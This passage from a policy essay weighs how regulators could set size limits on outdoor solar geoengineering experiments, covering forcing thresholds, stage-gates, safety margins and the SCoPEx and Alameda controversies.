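| VI | Several plumes over about 100 km by 100 km | 2×10⁻⁵ to 2×10⁻⁴ |

The figures for Stages III to V assume tracks like the National Academies' example ship track. Those for Stage VI assume an average of 10 to 50 W/m² over the whole region. The last two stages each run for one to three months. Weaker brightening or shorter tests would give lower figures. Under these assumptions, the lower limit falls between Stages IV and V. A team that repeated Stage III more than a few times in a year would also reach it.

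Stages V and VI are therefore in the intermediate range, though they reach at most about 2% of the upper limit. They would gather statistics across different weather conditions or over a whole region, which the brief tests cannot do. In cloud brightening, too, stopping strictly at the lower limit would prevent researchers from answering one of the main questions about whether the method works.

Doherty and colleagues put a stage-gate between one scale and the next. At each gate, researchers and others would use physical and social measures to decide whether to go on. For every study, the team would have to state its scientific goals and how it would judge success, and work out which effects it could detect and how it would measure the study's impacts. These requirements make it harder to justify a larger test merely because a smaller one went well. Barros (2026), an editor at the journal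 that published the framework, notes that the framework also covers monitoring for harm, such as regional changes in temperature or rainfall.

The team designed even Stage VI to have no measurable effect on regional or global weather or temperature, which SilverLining calls a crucial safety feature. This is reassuring about climate effects, but the experiment could still be detectable. Satellites can detect a change in reflected sunlight over an area this size if it lasts long enough, and the experiment would be of little use if neither they nor the researchers' aircraft could detect the change. The lack of a measurable climate effect also doesn't settle whether three months of salt or reduced sunlight would harm anything living under the clouds.

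### Fourteen experiments in three phases

Redmond Roche and colleagues considered all the main methods together. They held an expert workshop and identified fourteen experiments that they judged scientifically useful and plausible: six on stratospheric injection, five on marine cloud brightening, and three on thinning high or mixed ice-and-water clouds so that more heat escapes to space. They sorted these into three phases:

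- Near-phase experiments are feasible both technically and under existing rules.
- Intermediate-phase experiments are technically feasible but would probably cross regulatory thresholds.
- Distant-phase experiments are plausible, but would need a comprehensive review and new forms of governance.

Redmond Roche and colleagues argue mainly against the habit of dividing experiments into small and large, because many plausible experiments fit neither category. These experiments could be scientifically valuable, but their governance remains underdeveloped. Dante McGrath, one of the team, made the same point in *New paper* (2026), an announcement from the Centre for Climate Repair at Cambridge University. SRM360 reports that the European Commission's scientific advisers divided experiments this way when they recommended a moratorium on deployment and large outdoor experiments, while supporting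 small, controlled ones under the right conditions.

IPSL's *Gaining a better understanding of solar geoengineering experiments*, a summary from a French group of climate laboratories, distinguishes experiments that study basic atmospheric processes from those that come closer to developing technology. It also describes a companion review of past experiments, which identified features that matter for governance, including whether researchers can measure the effects, whether the disturbance is reversible and under what conditions the experiment would stop. Two tests with equal forcing could differ in all of these ways.

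The criticism applies only partly to Parson and Keith, whose two limits had already divided experiments into three groups.

The three phases also do not correspond to ranges of forcing. The intermediate phase depends on the law, and Redmond Roche and colleagues paid particular attention to the European Union. A test with negligible forcing could be in the intermediate phase in a country with strict rules on releasing chemicals, and a much larger test could be near-phase in a country with hardly any rules. Researchers can use the phases to see which approvals they will need, and governments can use them to find gaps in their laws. But governments can't use them to decide what the rules should be, because changing the rules would move experiments from one phase to another.

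Most of the people who say intermediate experiments have high scientific value work on solar geoengineering. They may be right, and few others know enough to judge. But a regulator would want reviewers from neighbouring fields to ask whether scientists could learn more by spending the same money on better satellites or aircraft measurements of volcanic plumes.

### A single line, a sliding scale or stage-gates

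Governments could regulate tests that fall between the two limits in three main ways. They could draw a single line between the limits, allowing everything below it and barring everything above. They could use a sliding scale, on which the requirements grow with the size of the test, as Morgan and Ricke suggested for tests outside their allowed zone. Or they could require a series of stage-gates like those of Doherty and colleagues.

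| Approach | Predictability | Fit to risk | Room for drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single line | high, once regulators fix the method of calculation | poor | small, unless teams split tests or governments move the line |
| Sliding scale | fairly high if regulators publish the steps | better, as far as forcing reflects the risk | large, because each increase looks minor |
| Stage-gates | low, because approval depends on earlier results | potentially the best | depends on who decides and what happens by default |

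A single threshold is the easiest to explain and enforce. A threshold of 10⁻⁴ W/m², the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, would allow Reflective's small test and most versions of the last two cloud-brightening stages. It would bar Reflective's large test and the regional sulphate test, which is at twice that level. But it would treat a release of 10 tonnes the same as one of 300 tonnes, and a familiar material the same as a new one. It would also give every team a reason to design its test to fall just below it.

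With a sliding scale, a regulator could add a requirement at every tenfold increase. A test just above the lower limit might need only a national permit and an independent review. Ten times higher, the team might also have to consult neighbouring countries, and near the upper limit several governments might have to agree. This would focus most of the regulatory effort on the tests that produce the most forcing. But because each test needs only slightly more paperwork than the last, a team can move up the scale without anyone asking whether the programme as a whole should continue.

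Stage-gates address this by requiring someone to look at the results before a larger test can begin. Keith and colleagues proposed a similar process in 2014, in which researchers would move to the next phase only after a positive outcome from the previous one, and would at least reconsider if side effects were worse than expected. But they acknowledged that what counts as working or failing is ambiguous. A disappointing result can be a reason to stop or to run a bigger test that might explain it.

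Whether gates prevent drift therefore depends on their design. If the research team writes the criteria after seeing the results, a gate is little more than a progress meeting. A gate would be much stronger if the team published the stopping conditions before the first release, people with no stake in the programme made the decision, and the programme ended unless they voted to continue. Redmond Roche and colleagues call for similar "exit ramps", or planned ways to end a programme.

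The spacing of the gates matters too. Reflective's plan jumps from 10 to 25,000 tonnes, a factor of 2,500, whereas the cloud-brightening framework has six stages. It would be better to require researchers to justify any large jump, including with evidence that a smaller test could not answer the question, than to limit how much larger each test can be than the last. A tenfold limit, for example, would require three tests between Reflective's two, of roughly 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes. There is a scientific case for at least one of these sizes, since the 2014 sulphate test would have released 1,000 tonnes, but researchers should not have to release thousands of tonnes of SO₂ just to complete a sequence.

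Combining the approaches seems best for the intermediate range. Regulators could set minimum requirements by size, use stage-gates to decide whether a programme may grow, and keep an upper limit that no stage-gate approval can override. Teams would know in advance which procedures they faced, but not whether they would get approval. That loss of predictability is acceptable for tests hundreds or thousands of times larger than the lower limit.

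### Could a small deployment pass as an experiment?

*Solar geoengineering could start soon if it starts small* (Smith and Keith, 2024) argued that deployment need not begin at full size. People usually imagine deployment with large new fleets, but a small start would need much less. Some business jets can already fly at 15.5 km (Parson and Keith, 2024, *Solar Geoengineering*), and at middle latitudes 15 km is high enough to reach the stratosphere. In the tropics, aircraft would have to fly at about 20 km, and the existing ones that can do so carry only a few tonnes.

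Reflective's large test shows how similar such a start could be to an experiment. One or two modified wide-body airliners could deliver the daily 250 tonnes in two or three flights. If the same aircraft, crews and ground equipment operated all year instead of for 100 days, they would deliver about 91,000 tonnes, which is near or above the upper limit, depending on the conversion factor.

At Reflective's estimate of 0.1 °C per million tonnes, even 91,000 tonnes a year would cool the planet by less than a hundredth of a degree. Nobody would run a programme this small for the cooling, but a government might run one to gain experience, to establish a right to continue, or to put pressure on other countries. A programme that began at 25,000 tonnes a year and doubled annually would reach 10 million tonnes, enough for about 1 °C of cooling, in less than nine years. It would reach the upper limit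 within about two years. Until then, its size alone would not distinguish it from research. After that, governments willing to enforce a moratorium could stop it early.

Size also doesn't distinguish experiments from deployments at the small end of the scale. Make Sunsets, a small company, has launched weather balloons containing sulphur dioxide since 2023 and sells "cooling credits" for them. SRM360 describes this as clearly not a scientific activity. The launches are a deployment in purpose, but they are far smaller than many experiments.

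In *Field Experiments*, slides for a conference talk, Smith (2025) sees no "blurry line" between research and deployment in the tests that are likely to come first. These tests would release one planeload at a time, too little to have a physical effect anywhere, and Smith expects them to precede deployment by decades. This separation is convincing for a 10-tonne release, which would be useless as a deployment. It is much less convincing for 25,000 tonnes, and Smith also thinks experiments may grow in scale and geographic range once a group of cooperating states has started them.

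Parson and Keith have since changed their position. In 2024 they suggested extending the Overshoot Commission's moratorium to small deployments that build towards global ones, because these might soon cause international conflict. They still wanted to exempt small-scale research. More countries would have to join this moratorium than one covering only large deployments, because countries that could never run a global programme could run a small one. Smith gives the hypothetical example of Chile and New Zealand announcing joint trials.

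If a moratorium bars small deployments but permits experiments of the same size, regulators have to tell them apart by purpose. Concealment, which Parson and Keith warned about in 2013, is less of a problem at this size because a programme with airliners and an airbase is hard to hide and satellites can track its particles. Its operators could mislead people only about its purpose.

Regulators could check several features of a proposed release without judging anyone's motives. According to IPSL, Redmond Roche and colleagues did not count private stratospheric releases as formal experiments if they lacked peer-reviewed protocols, suitable instruments or transparent monitoring. A well-run deployment might meet all these conditions, because any responsible government would monitor its effects. But an experiment should also have a question that can be answered by releasing a known amount of material,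 and a date when the releases end. Smith notes that countries outside the programme would want agreed ceilings on the mass and frequency of releases. If the permit for a 25,000-tonne test included a ceiling and an end date, flying a second season without new approval would violate it, even if the operators still called the flights research.

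## Setting a limit before the effects are known

Ceilings, sliding scales and stage-gates all require someone to choose numbers before the tests take place. A sceptic can object that this is circular:

1. A size limit should separate harmless tests from harmful ones.
2. To draw that line, regulators have to know how harm grows with the size of a release.
3. Researchers want to run the tests partly to find out how harm grows with size.
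4. So nobody can justify a limit before the tests.

The second premise is too strong. Regulators would need to know the whole relationship between release size and harm to find the largest harmless release, but to choose a harmless one, they only need to know that the harm at that size cannot exceed some small amount. An engineer can be sure that a road bridge will carry a bicycle without knowing what load would bring it down. However, a limit set this way will probably be lower than necessary and will bar some harmless tests.

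The third premise is true of some harms but not others. *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (Waxman, Spector and colleagues, 2026) sets out the views of Stardust Labs, the company behind the silica dispersal experiments. The company expects existing data, laboratory work and small field experiments to answer most questions about health, ecosystems and atmospheric chemistry, but it accepts that no small experiment can measure the effect on the climate. Regulators therefore gain nothing by waiting for small tests to show how climate harm grows with the size of an experiment.

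Waxman and colleagues want these field experiments to "carry no biological, chemical, environmental, or climatic impacts". Someone still has to establish before the first release that an experiment will have no such impacts.

### Comparison with things that already happen

Morgan and Ricke pointed out, without giving figures, that aircraft and rockets already release significant quantities of particles and gases in the stratosphere, and that some early tests would have no larger effects. Reflective has since estimated how a 10-tonne release of SO₂ would affect ozone and rain by scaling down from much larger releases, as it did for temperature. The last column below is calculated from Reflective's figures.

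| Effect | Larger release used for scaling | Estimate for 10 tonnes | Yardstick | How far the estimate is below the yardstick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polar ozone | La Soufrière eruption: 300,000 tonnes, 0.6% loss | 0.00002% loss | daily variation of about 1% | 50,000 times |
| Monsoon rain | simulation of 30–40 million tonnes a year: 1.5 mm a day less | 0.000015 mm less over a month | rain gauges accurate to about 0.1 mm | 7,000 times |

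Linear scaling is as crude here as it is for temperature, but these estimates would also have to be thousands of times too low for the effects to be measurable.

Reflective's calculation for acid rain is less sound. Reflective takes the acid near Kilauea, a Hawaiian volcano, scales it down to 10 tonnes of SO₂ and adds the result to neutral water. The Kilauea figure must be for a cubic metre of air, because a cubic metre of water with so little acid would be strongly alkaline. But Reflective adds the acid to a cubic metre of water, far more than a cubic metre of air contains. A simpler calculation supports the same conclusion. If all 10 tonnes became sulphuric acid and came down in a year's rain over one hemisphere, the acidity of ordinary rain would rise by less than one part in a million. If it all fell on a hundredth of that area, the increase would be about 0.005%.

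Comparisons like these work when the substance is already known in the place where it would be released. Volcanic eruptions provide good evidence about SO₂ in the stratosphere. Solid-fuel rockets leave aluminium oxide there, which gives a small test of that material a rough precedent, but coated silica spheres have none.

### A wide safety margin

Toxicologists routinely set exposure limits without fully knowing how harm grows with dose. They find the highest concentration that caused no harmful effect in tests and divide it by a safety factor. Waxman and colleagues propose this method for particles that reach the ground and give a typical factor of 100 to 1,000. A factor of 100 is often the product of ten for differences between species and ten for differences between individuals.

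A similar calculation for the climate could start with the 2024 Ruang eruption, whose 300,000 tonnes of SO₂ had no measurable effect. Dividing by 100 to 1,000 gives a limit of 300 to 3,000 tonnes. One of Reflective's 10-tonne releases is 30,000 times smaller than the eruption and well below this limit, while the 25,000-tonne test is only 12 times smaller and exceeds it. Parson and Keith's upper limit, which corresponds to roughly 30,000 to 100,000 tonnes, is only 3 to 10 times smaller than the eruption.

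The Ruang eruption is weaker evidence than a toxicology test because it has no control group. Natural variability could have hidden a real but modest change in rainfall, which is a reason to prefer the factor of 1,000. The resulting 300 tonnes is still at least 30 times the mass that corresponds to the lower limit. Regulators could therefore defend the lower limit for SO₂'s effects on climate without any results from outdoor tests, and could probably defend a somewhat higher one.

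A safety margin doesn't work for every harm. Waxman and colleagues note that some tests, such as those for cancer, may classify a compound as unsafe at any exposure. The method also needs an observed starting dose, which doesn't exist for a new material in the stratosphere.

### Starting low and revising

Regulators could also begin with a very low limit and change it as results come in. This approach suits harms that appear quickly, close to the release, and even in small experiments. If particles clump together or take up gases faster than expected, a team sampling the plume may find out within weeks.

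Raising the limit after uneventful small tests does not work for harm to the climate, because small tests cannot reveal it. Even a hundred of them would be no evidence that a very large test was safe for the climate. Reflective's *Climate Response Monitoring*, an entry in its list of uncertainties, includes surface climate among the impacts that people could learn about only from deployment.

Waxman and colleagues nevertheless want any stratospheric system to start with a gradual pilot phase. Once the particles caused more than 0.03 W/m² of global forcing, operators should be able to calculate it to within about 10% by measuring the particles. At about 0.3 W/m², they should be able to measure the change in the Earth's energy balance directly. These levels are 3 and 30 times Parson and Keith's upper limit. *Composite sub-micron solid particles* (2026), another Stardust paper, sets a design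 target of about 0.25 W/m² per million tonnes. At that target, the larger pilot would need 1.2 million tonnes of particles a year, about an eighth of the deployment the company has in mind. Such a pilot would check that the system produced the planned forcing, but regulators would have to accept most of the uncertainty about rainfall before the pilot began.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem with waiting for better evidence before setting limits on a technology. Society can steer it most easily in its early stages, when people know too little about its effects to steer it well. By the time the effects are clearer, many features of the technology may be hard to change.

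The National Academies wrote in 2021 that solar geoengineering involves a "particularly acute form" of this dilemma. Its effects would be worldwide and last for generations, and institutions that could manage them on behalf of everyone affected hardly exist. Modellers also have to make important choices early, because even simulating stratospheric injection requires choosing an altitude, a latitude and an amount of warming to offset. These choices change the simulated side effects and can influence which designs researchers pursue and whether the public accepts them.

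The committee responded partly by calling for research on the design of the programme itself, including who would decide, and how, that scientists had learned enough to abandon the idea or take it further. But in the same chapter it recommended its limit of 1,000 kg per experiment, so it evidently thought it could choose a number despite what was still unknown.

The dilemma weakens the circularity argument because waiting would make a strict limit harder to introduce. By the time large tests had supplied the missing evidence, there would be modified aircraft, trained crews and perhaps companies with investors. A limit is also usually easier to raise than to lower after people have built a programme around it. Both points favour setting a low limit early, but not one so low that researchers learn nothing, since a government might then have to decide on deployment using only models and evidence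 from volcanic eruptions.

An early limit can influence which technology researchers develop. If regulators set a mass limit for SO₂ first because they know the most about it, they give researchers a reason to keep working on SO₂, even if another material would turn out to be safer.

### Particles with no natural counterpart

The harms of SO₂ are fairly familiar, but the size of its effect is uncertain because the particles form only after release. According to Reflective's *Aerosol Size Distribution*, increasing their radius from 0.35 to 0.5 micrometres roughly halves the cooling per tonne. One attraction of solid particles is that a manufacturer can fix their size in advance. According to *From Particles to Policy* (2026), they are a better match than SO₂ for a system that several countries would run and monitor together. Fixing the size in advance is less of an advantage if the particles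 clump. Engineered particles also lack the evidence about possible chemical side effects that volcanic eruptions have provided for SO₂.

Stardust's proposed requirements for a full deployment include several numerical ceilings:

- The total ozone overhead may change by no more than 1 Dobson unit on average, or 3 units at high latitudes in spring.
- Direct reactions with the particles may change the amount of any stratospheric gas by no more than 0.01 Dobson units.
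- The lower stratosphere in the tropics may warm by no more than 1.5 °C, which is comparable to the warming after past eruptions such as Pinatubo.

Stardust's proposed standards are useful because outsiders can argue about them. But the ozone ceiling is slightly below what instruments can currently confirm, so governments would have to rely heavily on laboratory data and models. Governments would also be using the company's standards to judge its own product, and much of the early evidence comes from the company too. *Uptake of stratospheric species on minerals proposed for stratospheric aerosol injection* (2026), a laboratory study of how candidate minerals take up gases, has three co-authors who work at Stardust. In May 2026 Segev and colleagues listed the company's biosafety evaluation as still in preparation.

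The small amount of material limits some of its possible effects, whatever the material is. Waxman and colleagues estimate that even the particles for a full deployment would weigh about 1/300 as much as the ozone layer. If they only reacted with ozone directly, they could not destroy much of it. A catalyst is more dangerous because it can destroy ozone repeatedly. A chlorine atom in the stratosphere, for example, destroys roughly 100,000 ozone molecules before other reactions remove it.

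The ozone layer weighs about 3 billion tonnes. If a new material were as destructive as chlorine, tonne for tonne, 10 tonnes of it would destroy about a million tonnes of ozone, or 0.03% of the total, which is well below the daily variation. At the same rate, 25,000 tonnes would destroy most of the ozone layer. Nobody expects silica to do this, but that expectation rests on what chemists know about silica, not on the size of the test. For SO₂, scaling from La Soufrière suggests that 25,000 tonnes would reduce polar ozone by only about 0.05%, though the loss would depend on the place and time of release.

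Other effects depend on the number of particles. A shortage of particles on which ice or nitric acid can crystallise may limit ice clouds in the upper troposphere and some of the polar clouds that contribute to ozone loss. Scientists do not fully understand either process, so Waxman and colleagues recommend conservative requirements. Ten tonnes of half-micrometre silica spheres would contain about 8×10¹⁹ particles. Spread through a layer 5 km deep over one hemisphere, they would number about 60 per cubic metre, compared with typically thousands of natural ice-forming particles per cubic metre at those heights. The average effect of such a test should therefore be small, even if ice could form on every sphere, though a concentrated plume could still affect nearby clouds.

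Researchers can learn some of this without releasing anything. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a project, described in its *Exploring Climate Cooling*, that will put milligrams of limestone, dolomite and corundum in a container on a solar-powered glider. The glider will expose them to the stratosphere for hours to weeks and bring them back for analysis. This is a good first step for a new material because it needs no release limit. But it can't show how free particles clump or affect clouds, or how they change over a full year aloft.

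### Tests that nobody can stop

Morgan and Ricke would allow a longer time limit for very small amounts of Keith's self-levitating particles. This is reasonable for any harm that depends on total exposure, because one kilogram aloft for 50 years gives the same small exposure as 50 kg aloft for one year.

Starting with a low limit and revising it is much less useful for long-lived particles, because that approach relies on being able to stop, and researchers could not bring the particles down if they turned out to be harmful. Waxman and colleagues would require the forcing from any deployed system to fall by about two-thirds within roughly a year of the last release and to be negligible after about five years, which would rule out a particle that levitated for decades. Applying a similar rule to tests would be sensible, at least until researchers had tried a version that lost its lift after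 a few months.

### Clouds that respond unevenly

Scaling down the effects of a large salt release is an unreliable way to estimate what a small one will do to clouds, because the effect depends heavily on how clean the air already is. ARIA describes its planned sea-spray tests as "inherently benign" because they copy a natural process, but a cloud-brightening sprayer is useful only if it adds many more suitable particles than waves already do.

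Regulators can avoid much of this uncertainty by limiting a test's area and duration. Suppose a test affects 100 km² of cloud for one day in midsummer, when sunlight averages about 500 W/m² over the day. Even if the cloud went from reflecting none of that sunlight to reflecting all of it, which is more than any real cloud could change, the global annual-mean forcing would be only 3×10⁻⁷ W/m², less than a third of the lower limit. This bound holds however poorly scientists understand clouds, provided that the disturbance stays within the area, but it doesn't cover effects on local wildlife.

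ARIA mainly limits how long the effects last. The effects of every outdoor experiment it funds must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. The British cloud-brightening team would start no earlier than 2028, with bursts of spray lasting five to ten minutes. It would look for an effect on clouds only if those bursts went well. Another team would electrically charge a patch of fog the size of a football field, and the effects would last a few minutes at most.

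To apply a rule like this, regulators need to know how quickly an effect fades, which is often easier to predict than how harm grows with an experiment's size. But the wording leaves some gaps. Sea salt can stay in the air for days, so its effects can "dissipate" within 24 hours only if that means becoming too weak to matter, and someone has to decide when that happens. The rule also seems to exclude releasing even a gram of particles into the stratosphere, unless ARIA would count the release as reversible because the particles fall out over a year or two.

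### The smallest test worth doing

A limit should be high enough for researchers to learn something from the tests it allows. ARIA is funding a study of how large such a test has to be, and its grant letter, *Defining the minimum scale of an SAI test* (2025), offers Cornell University up to £444,970 for work from July 2025 to July 2027. Douglas MacMartin, who helped write up the 2014 Harvard workshop, leads the project with Daniele Visioni.

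The project involves no outdoor work. The team will use theory and models to find the smallest release that could substantially reduce uncertainty about how particles behave in the stratosphere. According to the project description in ARIA's *Complaint and Environmental Information Regulations 2004 Request* (2026), a reply to a member of the public, the answer should help researchers design low-impact tests and help others prepare oversight. The title in the grant letter describes the study as a first step towards an "outdoor large scale experiment", while the public description refers only to "an outdoor experiment".

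Reflective's figures are the most specific for stratospheric SO₂ until the Cornell team reports, but they are provisional. Reflective says it needs more research to refine the 25,000-tonne figure and does not yet know how many 10-tonne releases would be enough. The table compares the test size each question seems to need with what regulators can establish in advance.

| What researchers want to learn | Approximate size needed | Can regulators bound the harm beforehand? |
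| --- | --- | --- |
| How a new material ages in the stratosphere | milligrams in a container | yes, since nothing escapes |
| How SO₂ forms particles in a plume | 10 tonnes per release | yes, with a wide margin |
| How those particles grow, spread and fall out | 25,000 tonnes over a season | partly, with a margin of about 12 below Ruang |
| How the climate responds | at least 0.4 W/m² for a decade | no |

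The circularity argument is weak in practice for the questions in the first two rows, because regulators can set a limit that keeps experiments safe but still informative. The argument is stronger against the 25,000-tonne test and much stronger against any test of the climate response.

Better tracking can also reduce the size of the release an experiment needs. Waxman and colleagues suggest tagging manufactured particles so that researchers can tell where and when each one was released. With good enough tags and instruments, a release much smaller than 25,000 tonnes might be enough to study how particles spread, though it would not show how sulphate droplets grow.

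### Who should raise a limit

Studies of the smallest useful test will create pressure to raise any limit set below that size. The information a larger test would provide is a reason to want a higher limit, but it is not evidence that the test would be safe. The people who judge whether a test would be informative should not be the ones who judge whether it would be safe.

At ARIA, an independent committee examines each outdoor experiment and recommends approval, changes or refusal. ARIA's leadership makes the decision, publishes the recommendation and explains any disagreement, and committee members may criticise the decision publicly. This process is fairly open for single experiments, but an agency that has already chosen to fund the research should not make the final decision on a general limit. Waxman and colleagues also make governments, working together internationally, responsible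 for the rules. A national regulator could set the limit for small tests, with advice from chemists, ecologists and climate scientists who have no stake in the programme. Other governments should have a say once the effects could cross borders.

The evidence for raising a limit should address the harm that the limit is meant to prevent. Laboratory reaction rates and plume measurements could justify raising a limit that protects ozone, but only for the material and altitude studied. To raise a limit that protects the climate, regulators would need better models or new observations of volcanic eruptions, and they should give no weight to a series of small tests in which nothing happened.

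One of ARIA's projects is already set to expand. Since January 2026 a team in northern Canada has been pumping seawater onto Arctic sea ice to thicken it, starting with 0.1 km². If local communities are supportive, the team will expand the test to between 0.5 and 1 km². Local support is a fair condition for expansion, but it shows only that people accept a larger test. The team also needs evidence that the smaller test did no damage. ARIA requires environmental monitoring and says it will halt an experiment if unexpected impacts appear.

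Regulators could review the limit on fixed dates, perhaps every five years, rather than whenever a team asks, so that it does not rise just because researchers want larger tests. They could publish in advance what evidence would justify an increase, and leave the limit unchanged if that evidence did not appear. Reviewers should also be able to lower the limit. For example, if a manufacturer doubled the sunlight that a tonne of particles reflects, the mass limit for those particles should fall by half. Similarly, a compute threshold for AI becomes too lenient when developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute.

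## Whether small size settles the matter

Allowing every experiment below a certain size means judging them all to be both physically safe and legitimate. An experiment is legitimate if the team has the right to run it, given who decided, who knew about it and what it is for. A nurse who takes a teaspoon of blood from a sleeping patient does no harm but still needs permission. Conversely, a town could freely agree to a test that turned out to be dangerous.

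Small size is good evidence that an experiment is safe, at least for the climate, but it is much less clear whether it is also evidence of legitimacy. Hamilton complained that Parson and Keith wrote "as if the only risks that matter are physical impacts on the environment". Two experiments that ended in 2024 are a useful test of this complaint, because both were very small and both met opposition.

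### SCoPEx

The Harvard team planned to send a balloon to about 20 km and release between 100 g and 2 kg of calcium carbonate. Propellers would mix the particles into a column of air about 1 km long and 100 m across. The balloon would then travel back through the column to measure how the particles scattered light and changed the air's chemistry. Dykema, Keith and colleagues argued in *Stratospheric controlled perturbation experiment* (2014) that laboratory work and models could miss unknown chemical reactions.

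The effect on the climate would have been tiny. If 2 kg reflected as much sunlight as the same mass of SO₂ does in the most efficient published model, the global annual-mean forcing would be about 7×10⁻¹⁰ W/m², or 1/1,500 of the lower limit. The Keutsch Group also considered releasing sulphate, but less than an airliner emits in one minute.

The flight that caused the most trouble, planned for 2021, would have tested the balloon's propellers, winch and communications over northern Sweden, with no particles on board and no equipment for releasing them. According to Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?*, the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous Sámi organisations, objected that nobody had consulted it and that the approach did nothing about carbon emissions. Environmental groups saw the project as a step towards deployment. Opponents also feared effects that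 only a deployment could cause. E&E News' *Geoengineering faces a local vote with global consequences* reports that they worried about changes in the weather and a jump in temperature if spraying ended abruptly.

In March 2021 the project's independent advisory committee recommended suspending the flight until the team had consulted the Swedish public, including Indigenous people. That consultation never took place. In August 2023 the team told the committee that it had suspended work. Frank Keutsch, who led the project, ended it in March 2024.

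Harvard's announcement, Shaw and Stock's *An Update on SCoPEx*, gives no reason for ending the project. Keutsch told a reporter that it was time to focus on other research, according to Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down*. Keith thinks that publicity helped end the project and that the team had been too open with journalists.

### Alameda

The University of Washington team sprayed sea salt from the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum. The university's *Governance, Engagement and the CAARE Facility* describes bursts, usually of five to ten minutes, a few times a day and a few days a week. The team measured the particles up to 200 m downwind, where it expected them to be about the same size as particles reaching clouds in later tests at sea.

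The project was closer to the lower limit than SCoPEx was, but probably still below it. Suppose the team had sprayed the full 100 tons a year, and each tonne had reflected sunlight as effectively as a tonne of SO₂ does in the most efficient stratospheric model, but for three days instead of a year. The global annual-mean forcing would have been about 2.5×10⁻⁷ W/m², a quarter of the limit. This estimate excludes any effect on clouds, which the team was not trying to change at this stage.

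The 100-ton figure also mattered legally. The university hired a consulting firm, Farallon Strategies, to find out which approvals it needed. In its *Assessment of Approval Processes for Small-Scale Atmospheric Sea Salt Process Studies* (2024), the firm concluded that the study needed no federal air permit because it would emit less than 100 tons of particles a year. The firm thought the museum's existing permits covered most of the other approvals. The team did report the project to the US weather agency, NOAA, on 22 March 2024.

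The city government learned about the spraying from news articles in early April. The City of Alameda's *City responds to questions* explains that the city ordered a halt because the experiment violated the museum's lease. The city then hired its own consultants, who found little to no risk, according to the Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment*.

The council rejected the project anyway. City of Alameda's *City statement regarding small-scale atmospheric studies* (2024) lists four concerns:

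- The researchers had not notified the city or the public before they began.
- They had not approached the regional air, water and other regulators.
- The council wanted more analysis of possible health effects.
- The spraying was close to the public, and especially to young people.

The researchers said they were disappointed, and CBS News reports their view that the sprays were not cloud brightening and were not designed to alter the weather. That was true of this study, but it would not have reassured someone worried about later phases, because Farallon Strategies described the study as the first phase of a larger evaluation of cloud brightening, and each phase was to build on the one before.

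### Whether a number can win consent

The Swedish flight would have caused no forcing, so it would have passed any size limit. Passing one could not have saved the flight, because its opponents objected to the project's purpose and to the lack of consultation.

Alameda is a harder case for supporters of numerical limits, because the team was already relying on one. The 100-ton threshold is a reasonable way to decide which sources of air pollution need a federal permit. But applying for a permit is also one way other people hear about a project, so the exemption that made it easier to start spraying probably also made it harder to get consent.

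The case also shows a weakness in one of Parson and Keith's conditions, that teams register their plans publicly in advance. The Washington team filed a report with a federal agency, but the body that leased the site to the team's landlord still found out from the newspapers. A registry is useful for researchers and journalists, but teams need to tell the people next to a test site directly.

A better measure of harm might not have changed the result either. The city's consultants examined local health, which a limit on global forcing leaves out, and found almost nothing to worry about, but the council still asked for more analysis. Perhaps it would have accepted the same findings from a team that had approached it first.

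Two failed projects are weak evidence. Neither team consulted local people early, so the cases can't show whether a small test with good consultation would have gone ahead. They also don't show that openness is a mistake, because the Harvard team was open mainly with the press, and the Saami Council complained of being left out. Keith seems to have concluded that openness is a mistake, and suspects that the Washington team worked in a closed way partly in reaction to what happened at Harvard.

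Louise Bedsworth, who chaired the SCoPEx committee for part of its existence, worries about where this leads. In *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (Legal Planet, 2024), she quotes one of the project's leaders as saying that next time, "we won't be open in the same way".

It is also unclear whose consent a team needs. A United Nations report described the relevant community for solar geoengineering as everyone on Earth, but no team could get permission from that many people to release 2 kg of chalk. If only the neighbours count, a well-funded team can keep looking until it finds a willing town, and one city council can block research that matters to other countries. It seems fairer to let local people decide about the site and the local effects, and to leave the future of the research programme to national governments and international bodies.

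Opponents often have this larger decision in mind. Research summarised by IIASA, an international institute in Austria, found that opponents of early experiments use "geoengineering" less as a technical term than as a symbol of wider concerns, including the inequities of the carbon economy. A lower threshold would not address those concerns.

### Three views of a harmless test

Some scientists regard a test with trivial effects as ordinary science. Daniele Visioni, a leader of the Cornell study of minimum test size, argues this in MIT Technology Review's *Why new proposals to restrict geoengineering are misguided*. A single coal-fired power plant can emit more than 40,000 tons of SO₂ a year, while some proposed stratospheric tests would release only a few kilograms. Visioni finds it odd to place the tightest restrictions on releases meant to produce knowledge while leaving joyrides and bitcoin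 mining alone. Strict rules might also deter careful researchers while doing little to stop reckless ones.

Environmental scientists already release substances outdoors. The Keutsch Group mentions studies that expose crops to extra carbon dioxide and ozone, and one that released sulphur hexafluoride, a potent greenhouse gas, to track how pollution moves through a city. Talati adds a Florida experiment in which researchers put thousands of litres of lime-enriched seawater into an estuary. That example is especially relevant because it was also research on a climate intervention, carbon dioxide removal.

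The best evidence for this view may be Futerman and colleagues' finding that, by 2022, unrelated environmental research had answered several of the questions behind experiments that experts proposed at a 2016 workshop in Potsdam. If the knowledge itself were dangerous, that research should have been just as objectionable. This is a good reply to people who fear what researchers might learn, but it is less convincing to people who fear the equipment or the growth of a programme with deployment as a possible goal.

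A second group accepts that small tests can be safe but wants dedicated governance for them. In *Do Small Outdoor Geoengineering Experiments Require Governance?*, Jinnah, Talati and colleagues (2024) draw on their experience as members of the SCoPEx committee to recommend setting standardised or centralised rules before an experiment starts, as a way to lessen tensions. An ordinary safety review does not cover who is paying, who will own the results, whom the team should consult or what would follow a success, so without common rules every team has to improvise answers.

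The SCoPEx committee began its work when the project was already several years old. Bedsworth recalls that the committee looked like an afterthought, and that some people accused Harvard of creating it to justify the experiment. The committee could not influence choices the team had already made, and the two groups struggled over which should lead public engagement.

One objection is that SCoPEx had years of dedicated governance and never flew. Talati, who later co-chaired the committee, has heard both supporters and opponents of research conclude that governance can't work for small, early experiments, but completely disagrees. One project whose governance began late can't settle the question. But SCoPEx gives researchers a reason to ask for deadlines, since an open-ended review can stop a project without anyone deciding to reject it.

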